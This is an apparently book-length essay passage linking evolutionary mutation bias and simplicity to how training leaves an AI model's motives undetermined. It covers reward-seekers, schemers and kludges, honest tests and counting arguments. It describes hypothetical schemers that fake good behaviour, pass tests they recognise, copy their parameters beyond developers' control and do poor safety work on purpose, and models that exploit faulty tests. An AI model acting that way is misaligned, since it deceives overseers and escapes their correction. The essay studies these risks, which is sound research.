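One variant can arise more often than another even if every DNA letter is equally likely to mutate, because more combinations of letters may produce it. RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds back on itself, is a useful example because a computer can predict the folded shape from the letters. There are about 1.1 trillion possible chains of 20 letters, but they fold into only 11,219 shapes, and a few of those shapes account for most of the chains.

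In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) simulated populations that began with one common shape and recorded how long mutation took to produce each of the others. The most frequent shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations. After 2 billion generations, over 42% of the shapes that were a single mutation away from some version of the starting shape still hadn't appeared. They estimate that it would take more than 10 trillion generations for all of them to appear.

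They then made two shapes fitter than the starting one and let them compete, using chains of 12 letters and a population of 1,000. Mutation was about 45 times as likely to turn the starting shape into one of them as into the other. The more frequent shape usually spread first, even when the rarer one was much fitter. No single mutation led from one to the other, so a population that had reached the frequent shape couldn't easily switch to the fitter one. By the formula above, a rare shape with ten times the advantage would come first only about 18% of the time. Schaper and Louis found that at low mutation rates the frequent shape came first even more often than such formulas predict. While most of the population shared one chain that could mutate into the frequent shape, that shape kept arising in quick succession, and one of these mutants was likely to spread.

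The botanist Hugo de Vries remarked that natural selection might explain the survival of the fittest but not the arrival of the fittest. Schaper and Louis argue that the fittest variant may never arise, and call this effect the "arrival of the frequent". At higher mutation rates, the rarer shape in their contest appeared fairly regularly, so the effect is strongest when the difference in frequency is large or mutations are few.

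A shape that is common overall can still be out of reach of a particular population. About a quarter of all the shapes, including some common ones, could not be reached by a single mutation from any version of the starting shape. For the evolution of motives, the relevant question is therefore how often mutations would have produced concern or distress in the brains that already existed. The share of all imaginable genomes that would produce each motive is a much poorer guide.

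### Why simple forms might arise more often

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, suggest that simplicity is a partial guide to which variants arise often. A monkey typing at random is extraordinarily unlikely to type the digits 01 500 times in a row. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey needs to type only the 21 characters of an instruction to print "01" 500 times, which is still unlikely but vastly less so. A string of 1,000 digits with no pattern has no such short program. Genes resemble the program more than the printed digits, since development turns them into a body.

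The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can calculate this exactly, so Dingle and colleagues estimate it by how far a computer can compress a description of the thing. Their result is an approximate ceiling on the probability P(x) that random inputs, such as random genes, produce the output x:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x)−b)

Here K(x) is the estimated complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the system but not on x. The more complex an output is, the lower the limit on how often it can arise. For RNA chains of 55 letters, a was 0.32 and b was 3.2, so a shape with a complexity of 40 can arise from at most about one random chain in 65,000, and a shape with a complexity of 50 from at most about one in 600,000.

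The ceiling exists because any common output has a short description. Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English. Similarly, someone who knew how a system worked could list all its outputs and give the most common ones the shortest codes. An output that arises once in 1,024 tries needs a code of only about ten binary digits, so its complexity can't be much more than ten. An output with a much higher complexity must therefore arise less often than once in 1,024 tries.

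This works only if the system itself is simple. Otherwise, describing an output also requires a long description of the system, and the code is no longer short. Dingle and colleagues showed this with a system that combined 32 inputs using a grid of 1,024 random numbers. It produced some outputs far more often than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rare ones. The argument also requires far more possible inputs than outputs, among other conditions.

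Even where these conditions hold, a simple output may be rare, because the formula gives only its maximum probability. And if each simple output is 1,000 times as likely as each complex one, but there are a million times as many complex outputs, most random inputs will produce a complex one.

### Symmetrical proteins and stick figures

Many proteins work in clusters of several units. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, analysed 34,287 known protein structures and found that the common arrangements were simple and highly symmetrical. Symmetry might make clusters more stable or useful, so the researchers tested whether mutation alone could produce the pattern. They simulated square tiles that stick together according to instructions in their genes, and gave all of the roughly 13 million possible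 16-tile shapes the same fitness. The 17 most symmetrical shapes made up about 30% of those that evolved, more than 200,000 times their share of the possibilities.

This is the closest parallel so far to a choice between equally fit motives. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles, but so many were symmetrical because mutation produced symmetrical shapes more often. A symmetrical shape can be built by repeating the same few instructions, which leaves the rest of the genome free to vary. The simulation shows that real protein clusters could be mostly symmetrical without selection for symmetry, but it doesn't rule out such selection.

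Johnston and colleagues also looked at natural RNA chains of 30 letters. About 3 million shapes are possible, but a database of natural molecules contained only 17,603 of them. Shapes that were common among random chains also tended to be common in nature. The researchers then varied 156 chemical settings at random in a model of the yeast cell cycle and tracked the rise and fall of one group of molecules. The natural pattern was the simplest they found and the most likely to arise.

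Growth may work in a similar way. For his book *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins wrote a program that draws branching stick figures called biomorphs. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of a figure's lines, and a ninth sets its number of growth stages. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, examined about 46 million combinations of gene values. A figure that stops growing early never uses some of its genes. In their version, each unused gene could take any of seven values without changing the figure, so at least 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations produced each figure with three unused genes. Simple figures therefore arose far more often, and in simulations they could spread first even when a rarer figure was fitter.

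But most of the figures Dawkins showed in his book are complex, and Martin and colleagues estimate that each comes from only a couple of combinations. Mutation is not much more likely to produce one figure than another equally complex one. If concern and distress are about equally complex, simplicity won't predict which arises first either.

### Which motive is simpler?

The calculation at the start of this section applies to any inherited variant, including a motive. Simplicity bias is much harder to apply to motives, because nobody has measured how genes map to them or how often mutation produces one rather than another. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers don't yet know in general which systems have the bias. Martin and colleagues cite a study that found it in a highly simplified model of how nervous systems develop, but that is weak evidence about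 a motive such as the desire for a child's welfare.

Johnston and colleagues add that the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes, where a population already contains plenty of variation in every direction. How strongly a parent cares probably depends on many genes. A bias in mutation may therefore have affected which kinds of motive first appeared, but had little effect on how strong they later became.

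Even if brains favour simple motives, it isn't obvious which motives are simple. Defenders of psychological egoism sometimes argue that their theory is simpler because it explains everything people do by one kind of ultimate desire. Sober and Wilson answered in *Unto Others* that which theory is simpler depends on what one counts. A hedonist and a pluralist might both pursue the same ten things, including their child's welfare. The hedonist has one ultimate desire, for pleasure, and ten beliefs about what will bring it. The pluralist wants each of the ten things for its own sake, and so has ten ultimate desires but doesn't need the ten beliefs. The hedonist is simpler if we count desires, but not if we count beliefs. Counting both gives 11 items for the hedonist and ten for the pluralist, but this means little unless a belief and a desire are equally complex.

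To judge how easily a motive evolves, we should count only what the genes have to supply. A hedonist can learn from experience that a happy baby is pleasant to be with, so the genes don't have to supply that belief. This makes hedonism look easier to produce, at least in an animal that already feels pleasure and distress. But Stich's hedonist, which best withstood Sober and Wilson's argument, relies on a belief-like state that doesn't change with experience. If genes have to supply this state, hedonism loses much of its advantage. Concern for the infant may also require little that is new. In an animal that already wants food and a dry nest, a mutation might only have to add the infant to the things it wants.

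Kolmogorov complexity doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for an output of a million digits, but for something as brief as "keep the child safe", it could easily exceed the difference between two motives. For an animal, the closest equivalent to the programming language is whatever its brain already contains. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* partly allows for this by proposing an upper limit on the chance of a mutation from one form to another, based on how much information it takes to describe the new form given the old one.

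The same paper discusses an objection from the biologist Isaac Salazar-Ciudad, who thinks "bias" is the wrong word because biologists imagine a range of possible forms and are then surprised when development produces only some of them. The paper replies that "bias" means only that evenly distributed mutations lead to unevenly distributed forms. That use of the word is reasonable, but the objection is a useful warning about the list of rival motives, which philosophers drew up by asking what a person could conceivably want. Development in mammals may be unable to produce some of those motives.

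### Short descriptions, easy growth and low running costs

People who call a motive simple may mean that it is simple to describe, that it is simple to grow, or that it takes few resources to run. A motive can be simple in one of these senses but not another, just as a short program can calculate the digits of π but takes a long time to produce a trillion of them.

A desire to leave as many descendants as possible is simple to describe, but it may be very hard for a brain to develop, since the brain would need some representation of descendants, including ones not yet born. Acting on the desire would also take a lot of computation, because the animal would have to work out how each choice affected its grandchildren. A taste for sugar is harder to describe, since a full list of the molecules that taste sweet would be long, but it requires only a suitable receptor on the tongue and a connection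 to the brain's reward system. An animal with these can enjoy a ripe fig without calculating anything.

How easily a motive grows determines its mutation rate, μ. A short description matters only if it makes the motive easier to grow, as it seems to for RNA shapes and tiles. The resources a motive uses when it runs are part of C in the fitness formula, and selection can act on them once the motive exists. A motive that uses few resources may therefore almost never arise, even if it would spread well once it did.

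Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about genes for real friendship concerns only the length of a description. How likely such genes were to arise also depends on what earlier brains could easily grow.

Biologists could start to measure how often different motives arise in mice by letting mutations build up in many separate lines under as little selection as possible, as geneticists already do to measure mutation rates. They could then check how often parental care changed, and whether the changed parents still looked after their pups when a drug relieved the parents' own distress. The experiment would take an enormous number of mice, and would show only what mutation produces in mice today, whose brains may differ in important ways from those of the first mammals that cared for their young.

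## How training on outcomes leaves an AI model's motives open

Outcome-based training depends on an AI model's behaviour much as natural selection depends on an animal's. For example, a model might get a reward when the computer programs it writes pass a set of tests. Its ultimate motive might be to write programs that work, to get the reward, or to get something else later that good results will help it obtain. If all three motives lead to the same programs, the model gets the same reward whichever one it has.

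Most such models are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs by calculating with a large number of adjustable parameters. Let θ stand for all of a network's parameters, and π_θ(a|s) for the probability that it takes action a in situation s. Its expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

Here τ is one possible course of events, P(τ) is its probability and R(τ) is the reward for it. The sum covers every possible course of events. If the network acts twice, then

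P(τ) = p(s₁) × π_θ(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π_θ(a₂|s₂)

The environment determines the two p terms, and the developers choose R. The parameters affect the expected reward only through the two action probabilities. So if two networks have the same action probabilities in every situation that training can produce, they have the same expected reward, no matter how differently they calculate those probabilities.

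J(θ) corresponds to B in the fitness formula, the average payoff to behaviour. A reward for results alone has no counterpart to the other two terms, but developers can add them. They sometimes penalise long answers or large parameters, which works like C, the cost of building and running a motive. Scoring the model's written reasoning, or what they find inside the network, works like S, the effect of others perceiving the motive.

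### Networks that act alike can learn differently

Natural selection changes how common different variants are, whereas training changes the network itself. For a network that makes one decision at a time, the simplest method, called policy gradient, changes the parameters by

α × E[R ∇log π_θ(a|s)]

The step size α is a small number that the developers choose. The gradient ∇log π_θ(a|s) lists, for each parameter, how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises as that parameter increases. E is the average over situations and actions. Rewarded actions become more likely, and the parameters that most affect their probabilities change the most.

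If two networks act alike, they have the same rewards and the same probabilities. But the gradient also depends on how the parameters produce those probabilities, so the next training step can change the two networks differently.

Take the mazes in which the exit is always a green door. Suppose a program has to choose between a green door that leads out, for 1 point, and a brown door that leads nowhere, for 0 points. It chooses the green exit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

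z = x₁x₂ + g₁g₂

The parameters x₁ and x₂ make it respond to exits, and g₁ and g₂ make it respond to green paint. With an unrealistically large step size of 1, a single update has these effects:

| Network | x₁ and x₂ | g₁ and g₂ | Chance of choosing the green exit now | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 73% | 81% |
| B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 73% | 81% |
| C | 4 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 | 73% | 98.5% |

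Network C learns much faster than A because its small parameter is multiplied by 4, so a slight increase in it has a large effect. A and B learn equally fast, but in different directions. In A, the update leaves g₁ and g₂ at exactly zero, because increasing either one changes nothing while the other is zero. The same is true of x₁ and x₂ in B.

In a maze with a brown exit and a green dead end, A would have taken the exit 73% of the time before the update and B 27%. After the update, the figures are 81% and 19%. The same reward for the same behaviour has made the two programs behave more differently in this maze. Real networks rarely have parameters of exactly zero, so the effect is usually less extreme.

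Organisms that behave alike can also differ in how they are likely to evolve. In Lenski's experiment, for example, bacteria from later generations evolved the ability to grow on citrate much more often than those from earlier ones. But mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, whereas a training algorithm uses the reward to calculate which way to change each parameter.

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) looked for lasting effects of early training in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical parameters. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then received exactly the same training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and both were at least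 97%.

Their internal responses to the same images still differed. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match, the 16 pairs averaged 0.14. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the average was 0.19 after 50,000 shared updates, so the difference showed no sign of disappearing. It also appeared in networks that had learned all ten digits from the start but had learned the upright and sideways versions in different orders.

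Mutlu then froze the networks and trained a new final layer on each. With 50 labelled examples of each digit, the new layer was on average about 0.6 percentage points more accurate on the network that had started with 0 to 4. With 500, the difference nearly vanished. So networks with similar accuracy can differ slightly in what they learn from a few new examples. But the networks in each matched pair didn't behave quite identically, since they classified 3% of the images differently. A digit recogniser also presumably has no motives, so the experiment supports only the general point that similar performance can conceal lasting internal differences.

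### Policies competing inside one network

Training can be called a kind of selection, even though nothing in it breeds or dies, because a single network can contain several tendencies that compete for control of what it does. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model of this. The network follows each of several fixed policies with a certain probability, and training changes only these probabilities.

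Suppose a maze program heads for exits 30% of the time, heads for green doors 20% of the time and wanders the other 50%. The first two policies always earn 1 point, and wandering earns nothing. Whether training treats the two successful policies equally depends on the method.

One method, the natural gradient, adjusts each step to allow for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that its updates can take the same form as a standard equation for natural selection. With a step size of 1, a policy with share w and reward r has a new share of

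w × e^r / (average of e^r over all the policies, weighted by their shares)

This is the formula for the next generation's share, with e^r in place of relative fitness. The ratio of exit-seeking to green-seeking stays at 3 to 2, just as selection leaves the ratio of two equally fit motives unchanged. When wandering has almost disappeared, exit-seeking has a share close to 60% and green-seeking has one close to 40%.

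Plain policy gradient gives a different result. Each policy has an adjustable score that determines its share, and the score changes at a rate of

w × (r − average reward)

Because of the extra factor w, a policy gains faster than an equally rewarded one if the network already follows it more often. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same factor for agents that learn to play games against one another.

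| Share of wandering | Exit-seeking and green-seeking with the natural gradient | With plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% and 20% | 30% and 20% |
| 10% | 54% and 36% | 62% and 28% |
| 1% | 59% and 40% | 82% and 17% |

Barzdukas and colleagues proved that this happens for any number of policies, as long as they don't all earn the same reward. Among the policies with the highest reward, a more common one keeps growing relative to a less common one. As the wandering disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and the changes become very small. Nothing like genetic drift then occurs in this example, because exit-seeking and green-seeking lead to the same actions, so no action can favour one over the other.

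Training can therefore favor one of two policies that earn equal reward. In an ordinary population, a common variant has no advantage over an equally fit rare one, but under plain policy gradient a common policy can have one. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so a mixture of fixed policies is only a rough model of it, although Barzdukas and colleagues found that small language models could behave much like such a mixture.

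### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies similar reasoning to more capable AI systems. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that affects the AI's actions. A cleaning robot, for example, might have a simple pattern that moves its arm whenever it sees rubbish. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it, which a researcher could in principle measure by removing the pattern and seeing what changed. A pattern is selected when training increases its influence.

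Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions they represent as leading to a particular result. This is close to the definition of a motive used here, but Mallen and Shlegeris use motivations only to describe and predict what an AI does. They don't claim that the network contains a separate part for each one.

They then draw a graph of causes and effects. For a model that writes programs, part of it looks like this:

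actions → tests passed and good ratings → reward → influence after training → long-term results

A second AI model rates the programs. One can predict how strongly training will select a pattern by working out which actions the pattern would lead to, then following the arrows on the graph to see how much those actions increase the pattern's own influence after training. Often it is enough to find a motivation's aim on the graph, without predicting every action.

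Training can strengthen a motive even if the thing the model wants has no effect on training. Suppose a model wants a high number in the file where the developers record its rewards. If it can edit the file, it can get what it wants without earning any more reward, so training won't strengthen the motive. If it can't edit the file, the best way to raise the number is to pass the tests, so training strengthens this motive as much as it would strengthen a desire for the reward itself.

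In the simplest version of the graph, reward is the only thing that determines influence after training. Three kinds of motive can then be "maximally fit", meaning that no other motive would do more to increase its own influence:

| Kind | What the AI ultimately wants | Why it earns the highest reward | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after training | High reward is what it wants, or leads directly to it | Keep doing whatever would earn reward or keep it in use |
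| Schemer | A long-term result, such as a world with more paperclips | It needs influence after training to bring the result about | Try to gain long-term power |
| Kludge | Many smaller things, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Together, they lead to the best action in every training situation | Almost anything, depending on the mixture |

A reward-seeker, the most familiar kind of fitness-seeker, wants reward for its own sake, while a schemer wants it only as a means to something else. If the two write the same programs, they do equally well in training.

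Fitness-seekers can have different motives. Developers can test for this by truthfully offering an AI a high reward for doing something harmful, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. An AI that wants reward will accept, but one that wants influence after training will refuse because it expects the developers to retrain any model that accepts. The offer distinguishes these two motives just as the pill distinguishes the distressed parent from the concerned one.

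Schemers may not be maximally fit. If a schemer finds a better way to reach its goal than staying in favour with its developers, it may do that instead, for example by copying its parameters to a computer outside their control. It may also deliberately do poor work on AI safety. If it mistakes a decoy for a real chance to seize power, the developers may catch it and retrain it.

Varied training should favour broad motives over a kludge of narrow ones. When training adds a new kind of task, an AI that has only narrow motives may have none that suits the task. If the AI also has a broader motive, such as a desire for reward, and can work out what would earn reward, that motive will produce the right action and gain influence over the AI's behaviour. But if the developers use only a fixed rating model and a few kinds of test, a handful of narrow motives could be enough.

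### Motives that the developers intended

The motive that developers hope for usually doesn't earn the most reward. If they want the AI to write correct programs, but one test in 50 accepts only a wrong answer, an AI that wants only correct programs may lose 2% of its reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect intended motives to be at some disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed. Training could still produce these motives, because it rarely reaches the behaviour that earns the most reward, and minor unintended motives might make up the missing reward.

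When tests contain mistakes, a desire to follow instructions can earn less reward than a desire to cheat. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by repairing the tests. They can also change the instructions, for instance by telling the AI during training that it may exploit the mistakes. An AI that exploits them is then following instructions, so the two desires earn the same reward.

Developers also examine a model before releasing it and keep changing the training until they like the result, which adds something like the S term to the model's fitness. A reward-seeker that fails an honest test is no longer maximally fit, because the developers won't release it, but a schemer that recognises the test will pass. As in the trust game, inspection helps honest types only if the inspectors can detect enough of the mimics. Otherwise, it removes the reward-seekers and leaves the schemers.

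The schemer, however, must understand how training works, what will happen afterwards and whether a given situation is a test. An AI with a simple habit of writing programs that pass tests doesn't need to know any of this. Garson's objection to the hedonistic parent applies here too, since a motive that depends on more steps has more ways to fail. The schemer's disadvantage shrinks as AI systems get better at reasoning about their own situation.

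### What the model leaves out

In May 2026, Mallen clarified what the model is for. If only one way of behaving earns the highest reward, all the maximally fit motives lead to the same behaviour in training, but Mallen argued that the difference between them affects what happens later. Suppose two AI models both exploit faulty tests. If one does so because it wants reward, a more capable version might look for entirely new ways to get reward, including by manipulating people. If the other has only a collection of habits that suited its training, it is much less likely to find and pursue such strategies.

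Mallen compared this with how people vary in how much they want status, new knowledge or children. Selection favoured each of these desires in at least some of our ancestors, but these desires lead to very different lives today.

The clarification also mentions important omissions. An AI that reflects on its motives may revise them, and Mallen thinks reflection might be the main influence on what advanced AI systems want. AI systems that share memories or messages could also influence one another, much as people do through culture. A note that one copy of a model leaves in a shared memory may change how thousands of other copies behave, even if training never rewarded anything like it.

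The graph also leaves out the order of events. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that tries a crude way of cheating early in training, gets caught and never tries again, so it never discovers a subtler version that would have earned more reward. They concede that their model won't help much if such path dependence is common. They also expect it to be less useful if AI systems one day do most of the work of designing their successors, because those systems might shape their successors' motives directly.

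The model is therefore more useful for identifying possible motives than for predicting which of them an AI will have. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for the other influences, such as what the network learned before it received any reward.

### Can we read a goal from the parameters?

Developers can't use a model's behaviour in training to distinguish between equally rewarded motives, but they have complete access to its parameters, whereas no biologist has complete access to an animal's brain. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested how much they could learn from the parameters alone. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple tasks that required sorting points into two groups. They then trained further classifiers, known as probes, to identify from a network's parameters which task it had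 learned.

Neither the linear probes nor the ones that could detect more complicated patterns did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different sets of parameters can serve the same goal.

That conclusion goes well beyond the result. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their probes may have failed because of the kind of classifier they used. The order of the parameters could also have contributed to the failure. Ten interchangeable units in a network's middle layer can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders without changing what the network does, but each order gives a different list of parameters. A probe that reads the raw list has to learn that all these lists are equivalent.

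An easier way to find out what a network has learned is to run it on examples of both tasks and see where it succeeds. Since the parameters determine what the network does with each example, they contain this information even if the probes couldn't extract it. This test would fail only if the network did equally well on both tasks. Sorting points is also very different from having a motive, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether researchers could find a desire for reward in a large language model.

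Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt, for more philosophical reasons, that any measurement can objectively settle which description of a motive is right. A mouse running through a maze towards some cheese could be described as wanting that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or to eat now but not tomorrow. They recommend watching how AI systems behave in realistic simulations instead.

Some of these distinctions may have no definite answer, since a mouse needn't have any attitude to tomorrow's cheese, but others do. If an experimenter swaps the cheese for bread and the mouse loses interest, it didn't want just any food. An honest test can likewise show that an AI would give up a chance of release for immediate reward, even if nobody can find the word "reward" in its parameters. Simulations are also useful because they can include situations that training never did.

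### Is evolution a good guide to AI training?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the comparison with evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People now use contraception to have sex without having children, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to surprise their developers in a similar way. They expect this because natural selection and gradient descent, the family of training methods that includes policy gradient, both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior".

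Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ in important ways. AI models learn from human writing and artificial tasks, not from living in small groups that both cooperate and compete. Natural selection also has to work through a small genome, as in their conjecture about friendship. At two bytes each, the 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 1,000 times as much storage as the human genome. Gradient descent calculates how to change every parameter after each batch of text, and they think it learns far more from 1,000 batches than natural selection does in 1,000 generations.

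Natural selection has the advantage that it can change how the whole organism grows, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the numbers in a fixed design. Llama performs about 500 calculations in sequence to produce each small piece of text, though it does billions of others in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this short sequence made 2024's language models enormous collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structure. If they are right, those models were closer to kludges than to schemers or reward-seekers. They add that the guess was already harder to defend for 2025's models.

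These concessions weaken any argument that AI systems will or won't acquire particular human motives. But the equal-reward argument requires only a score that depends on behaviour, which gradient descent and natural selection both have, so the two don't need to be similar in speed or detail.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the comparison is misleading in a more basic way. He mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything that evolved earlier, while methods for controlling AI fail. He points out that evolution selects genes, which set up a brain's reward and learning systems, and that each brain then learns for itself. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. When the person dies, everything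 the brain has learned is lost unless others have learned it too.

AI developers normally train one large network directly, rather than training millions of small ones from scratch to choose the best starting point. Pope therefore rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another. Every person learns afresh, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs on different data. The differences in their behavior are weak evidence of what one trained network will do in a new situation.

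This is a good objection to using contraception to predict how AI models will behave. The reward searches by Singh and colleagues also worked on two levels, so they are a better model of evolution than of ordinary AI training.

Learning within a lifetime can also leave motives open. A child whose parents always praise them for helping at home may come to want the praise, or to want the family to be comfortable. The parents can't tell which until the child has a chance to help without anyone noticing. A change of circumstances can reveal an existing motive without a new training run. Many women who started taking the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up before it existed, and they didn't need new desires to use it.

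Other critics object to describing humans as a failed attempt to produce creatures that maximise fitness. On their view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a goal that selection pursues. When soot blackened English trees, birds overlooked dark peppered moths more often than light ones, so selection favoured dark wings. When the air became cleaner, selection favoured light wings again. It would be odd to say the moths had failed because they did not pursue fitness. Reward plays a similar part in the policy gradient formula, where R determines the size and direction of each step. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent R, let alone to have it as a goal.

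These critics also argue that evolution is reassuring. Selection favoured people who wanted sex, status and children, and most people still want them. So an AI trained to care about human welfare may keep caring about it.

One reply is that broad desires can lead to completely new behaviour when circumstances change. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible could now have hundreds with very little effort by donating sperm, yet hardly anyone tries. The critics answer that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured a desire to use them. Both sides are right about this example and mostly disagree about whether to call the result a failure.

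The claim that selection favoured people who wanted children has a more serious problem, which is that selection favoured having children and looking after them, whatever the motive. Training also leaves the motive open. Developers can reward answers that help people, but it doesn't follow that they have trained a model to care about people. The critics are right that fitness and reward needn't become goals, but we can't infer from this which goals take their place.

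Some also suggest that AI training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Developers choose the tasks and decide what to reward, much as dog breeders choose which animals to mate. Breeders turned wolves into dogs that mostly get on well with people, and unprovoked attacks are rare in most breeds. They add that developers have better tools than breeders, because developers don't have to wait for useful mutations and language models already have detailed concepts of human welfare.

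For control over behaviour, breeding is a better comparison to AI training than natural selection is. A breeder knows what they want, like Fodor's grandmother with her zinnias. But a breeder who wants affectionate dogs has to choose the ones that act affectionately, and these may include both dogs that love their owners and dogs that have learned that affection gets them fed.

The breeder can test them by having someone else provide the dinner. Developers can do the same with a model by adding situations in which the motives they want and the motives they fear lead to different actions. Each added situation reduces the number of motives that earn full reward. But a dog doesn't know that the breeder is testing it, while Barzdukas and colleagues note extensive evidence that advanced language models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. A schemer that recognises the test can behave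 as the developers hope.

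## What decides between equally rewarded motives in trained models

If two motives earn a model the same reward, something other than reward has to determine which one it ends up with. A motive's prior is how likely it is to arise before reward has acted on it. As a rough model, the odds of motive A over motive B after training are

P(A)/P(B) × f(A)/f(B)

where P(A) is the prior of A and f(A) is the factor by which training strengthens it. Suppose A starts out three times as likely as B. If both earn the same reward, f(A) and f(B) are equal and A is still three times as likely, which gives it a 75% chance. If B earned more and training multiplied its odds by ten, A's chance would fall to 23%. Real training can depart from this. Plain policy gradient, for instance, widens the lead of whichever policy is already more common.

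*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several influences on the prior. The table adds the random numbers from which training starts.

| Influence | How it could decide between equally rewarded motives |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text | It makes some characters, habits and associations likely before the model gets any reward |
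| Simplicity | One general motive may need fewer parameters than many narrow ones, which favours reward-seeking or scheming over a kludge |
| Speed | Motives that need less reasoning work faster, which favours habits over reward-seeking and reward-seeking over scheming |
| Order of training | A motive that already earns full reward leaves little for a later one to add |
| Random starting point | Small differences at the start may grow during training |
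| Behaviours tried | Training can't reward something the model never does |

Simplicity and speed can favor different motives. A schemer may also turn into a reward-seeker. If earning reward is all it ever does in training, the parts of the network that encode its long-term goal go unused and may gradually disappear.

### Counting goals

One well-known argument rests on the number of possible goals. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) observes that most motives have to be fairly specific to do well in training, such as wanting reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly any such goal gives it a reason to earn reward now and seek power later. Far more goals therefore lead to scheming than to the alternatives, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies less on a literal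 count than on the looser idea that such a large class of possibilities deserves serious weight until somebody gives a reason to dismiss it. He put the overall chance of scheming at about 25%.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Most of the disagreement is about whether we have such a reason.

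*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same counting argument would prove that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Of the parameter settings that fit the training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. Training is more likely to reach some settings than others, so the number of settings of each kind is little evidence of which kind it will produce.

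Suppose a million goals lead to scheming and only one doesn't. If all of them were equally likely, scheming would be almost certain. If each scheming goal were a ten-millionth as likely as the non-scheming one, the chance would be about 9%. The chance of scheming therefore depends on both the number of goals and their probabilities, and nobody knows the probabilities.

Defenders of the counting argument have replied that engineers chose today's methods partly because they work on new examples, and that nobody has yet had the chance to choose methods for avoiding scheming. Another reply is that a model can do well on new examples of the same kind as its training examples and still have the wrong goal. This reply is better because Belrose and Pope's comparison concerns examples of that kind.

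In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument with a creationist one. Creationists calculate the tiny odds that a working protein would assemble at random, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution can easily make one from the other. AI developers likewise start from earlier models and from text that people wrote, so they are not drawing a mind at random from all possible minds.

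Gyges is right about that, but a structured search can still lead to a bad result. Training may give a pretrained model a desire to please the people who rate its answers as easily as a desire to help them. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) argues that many goals developers didn't intend would earn high reward, but so would the intended goals and many variants of them. He also finds it hard to explain plausibly how a model would come to have most of the other conceivable goals.

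### Coins, colours and random seeds

In Carlsmith's version of the green-door example, developers reward a model for getting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things it encounters. Training harder removes models that chase red things or dawdle, but the developers have to add gold things that aren't coins, such as cupcakes, to separate a desire for coins from a desire for anything gold.

A year earlier, Lauro Langosco and colleagues had published an experiment of this kind. They trained an agent to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it.

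The agent did well on new levels as long as the coin was at the end, so it clearly shows that a network can generalise in the ordinary sense and still do the wrong thing when circumstances change. The result also fits a preference for simplicity, since running right doesn't require recognising a coin. But it is weak evidence about motives, because the agent may have aimed at the end of the level or may only have had a habit of running right.

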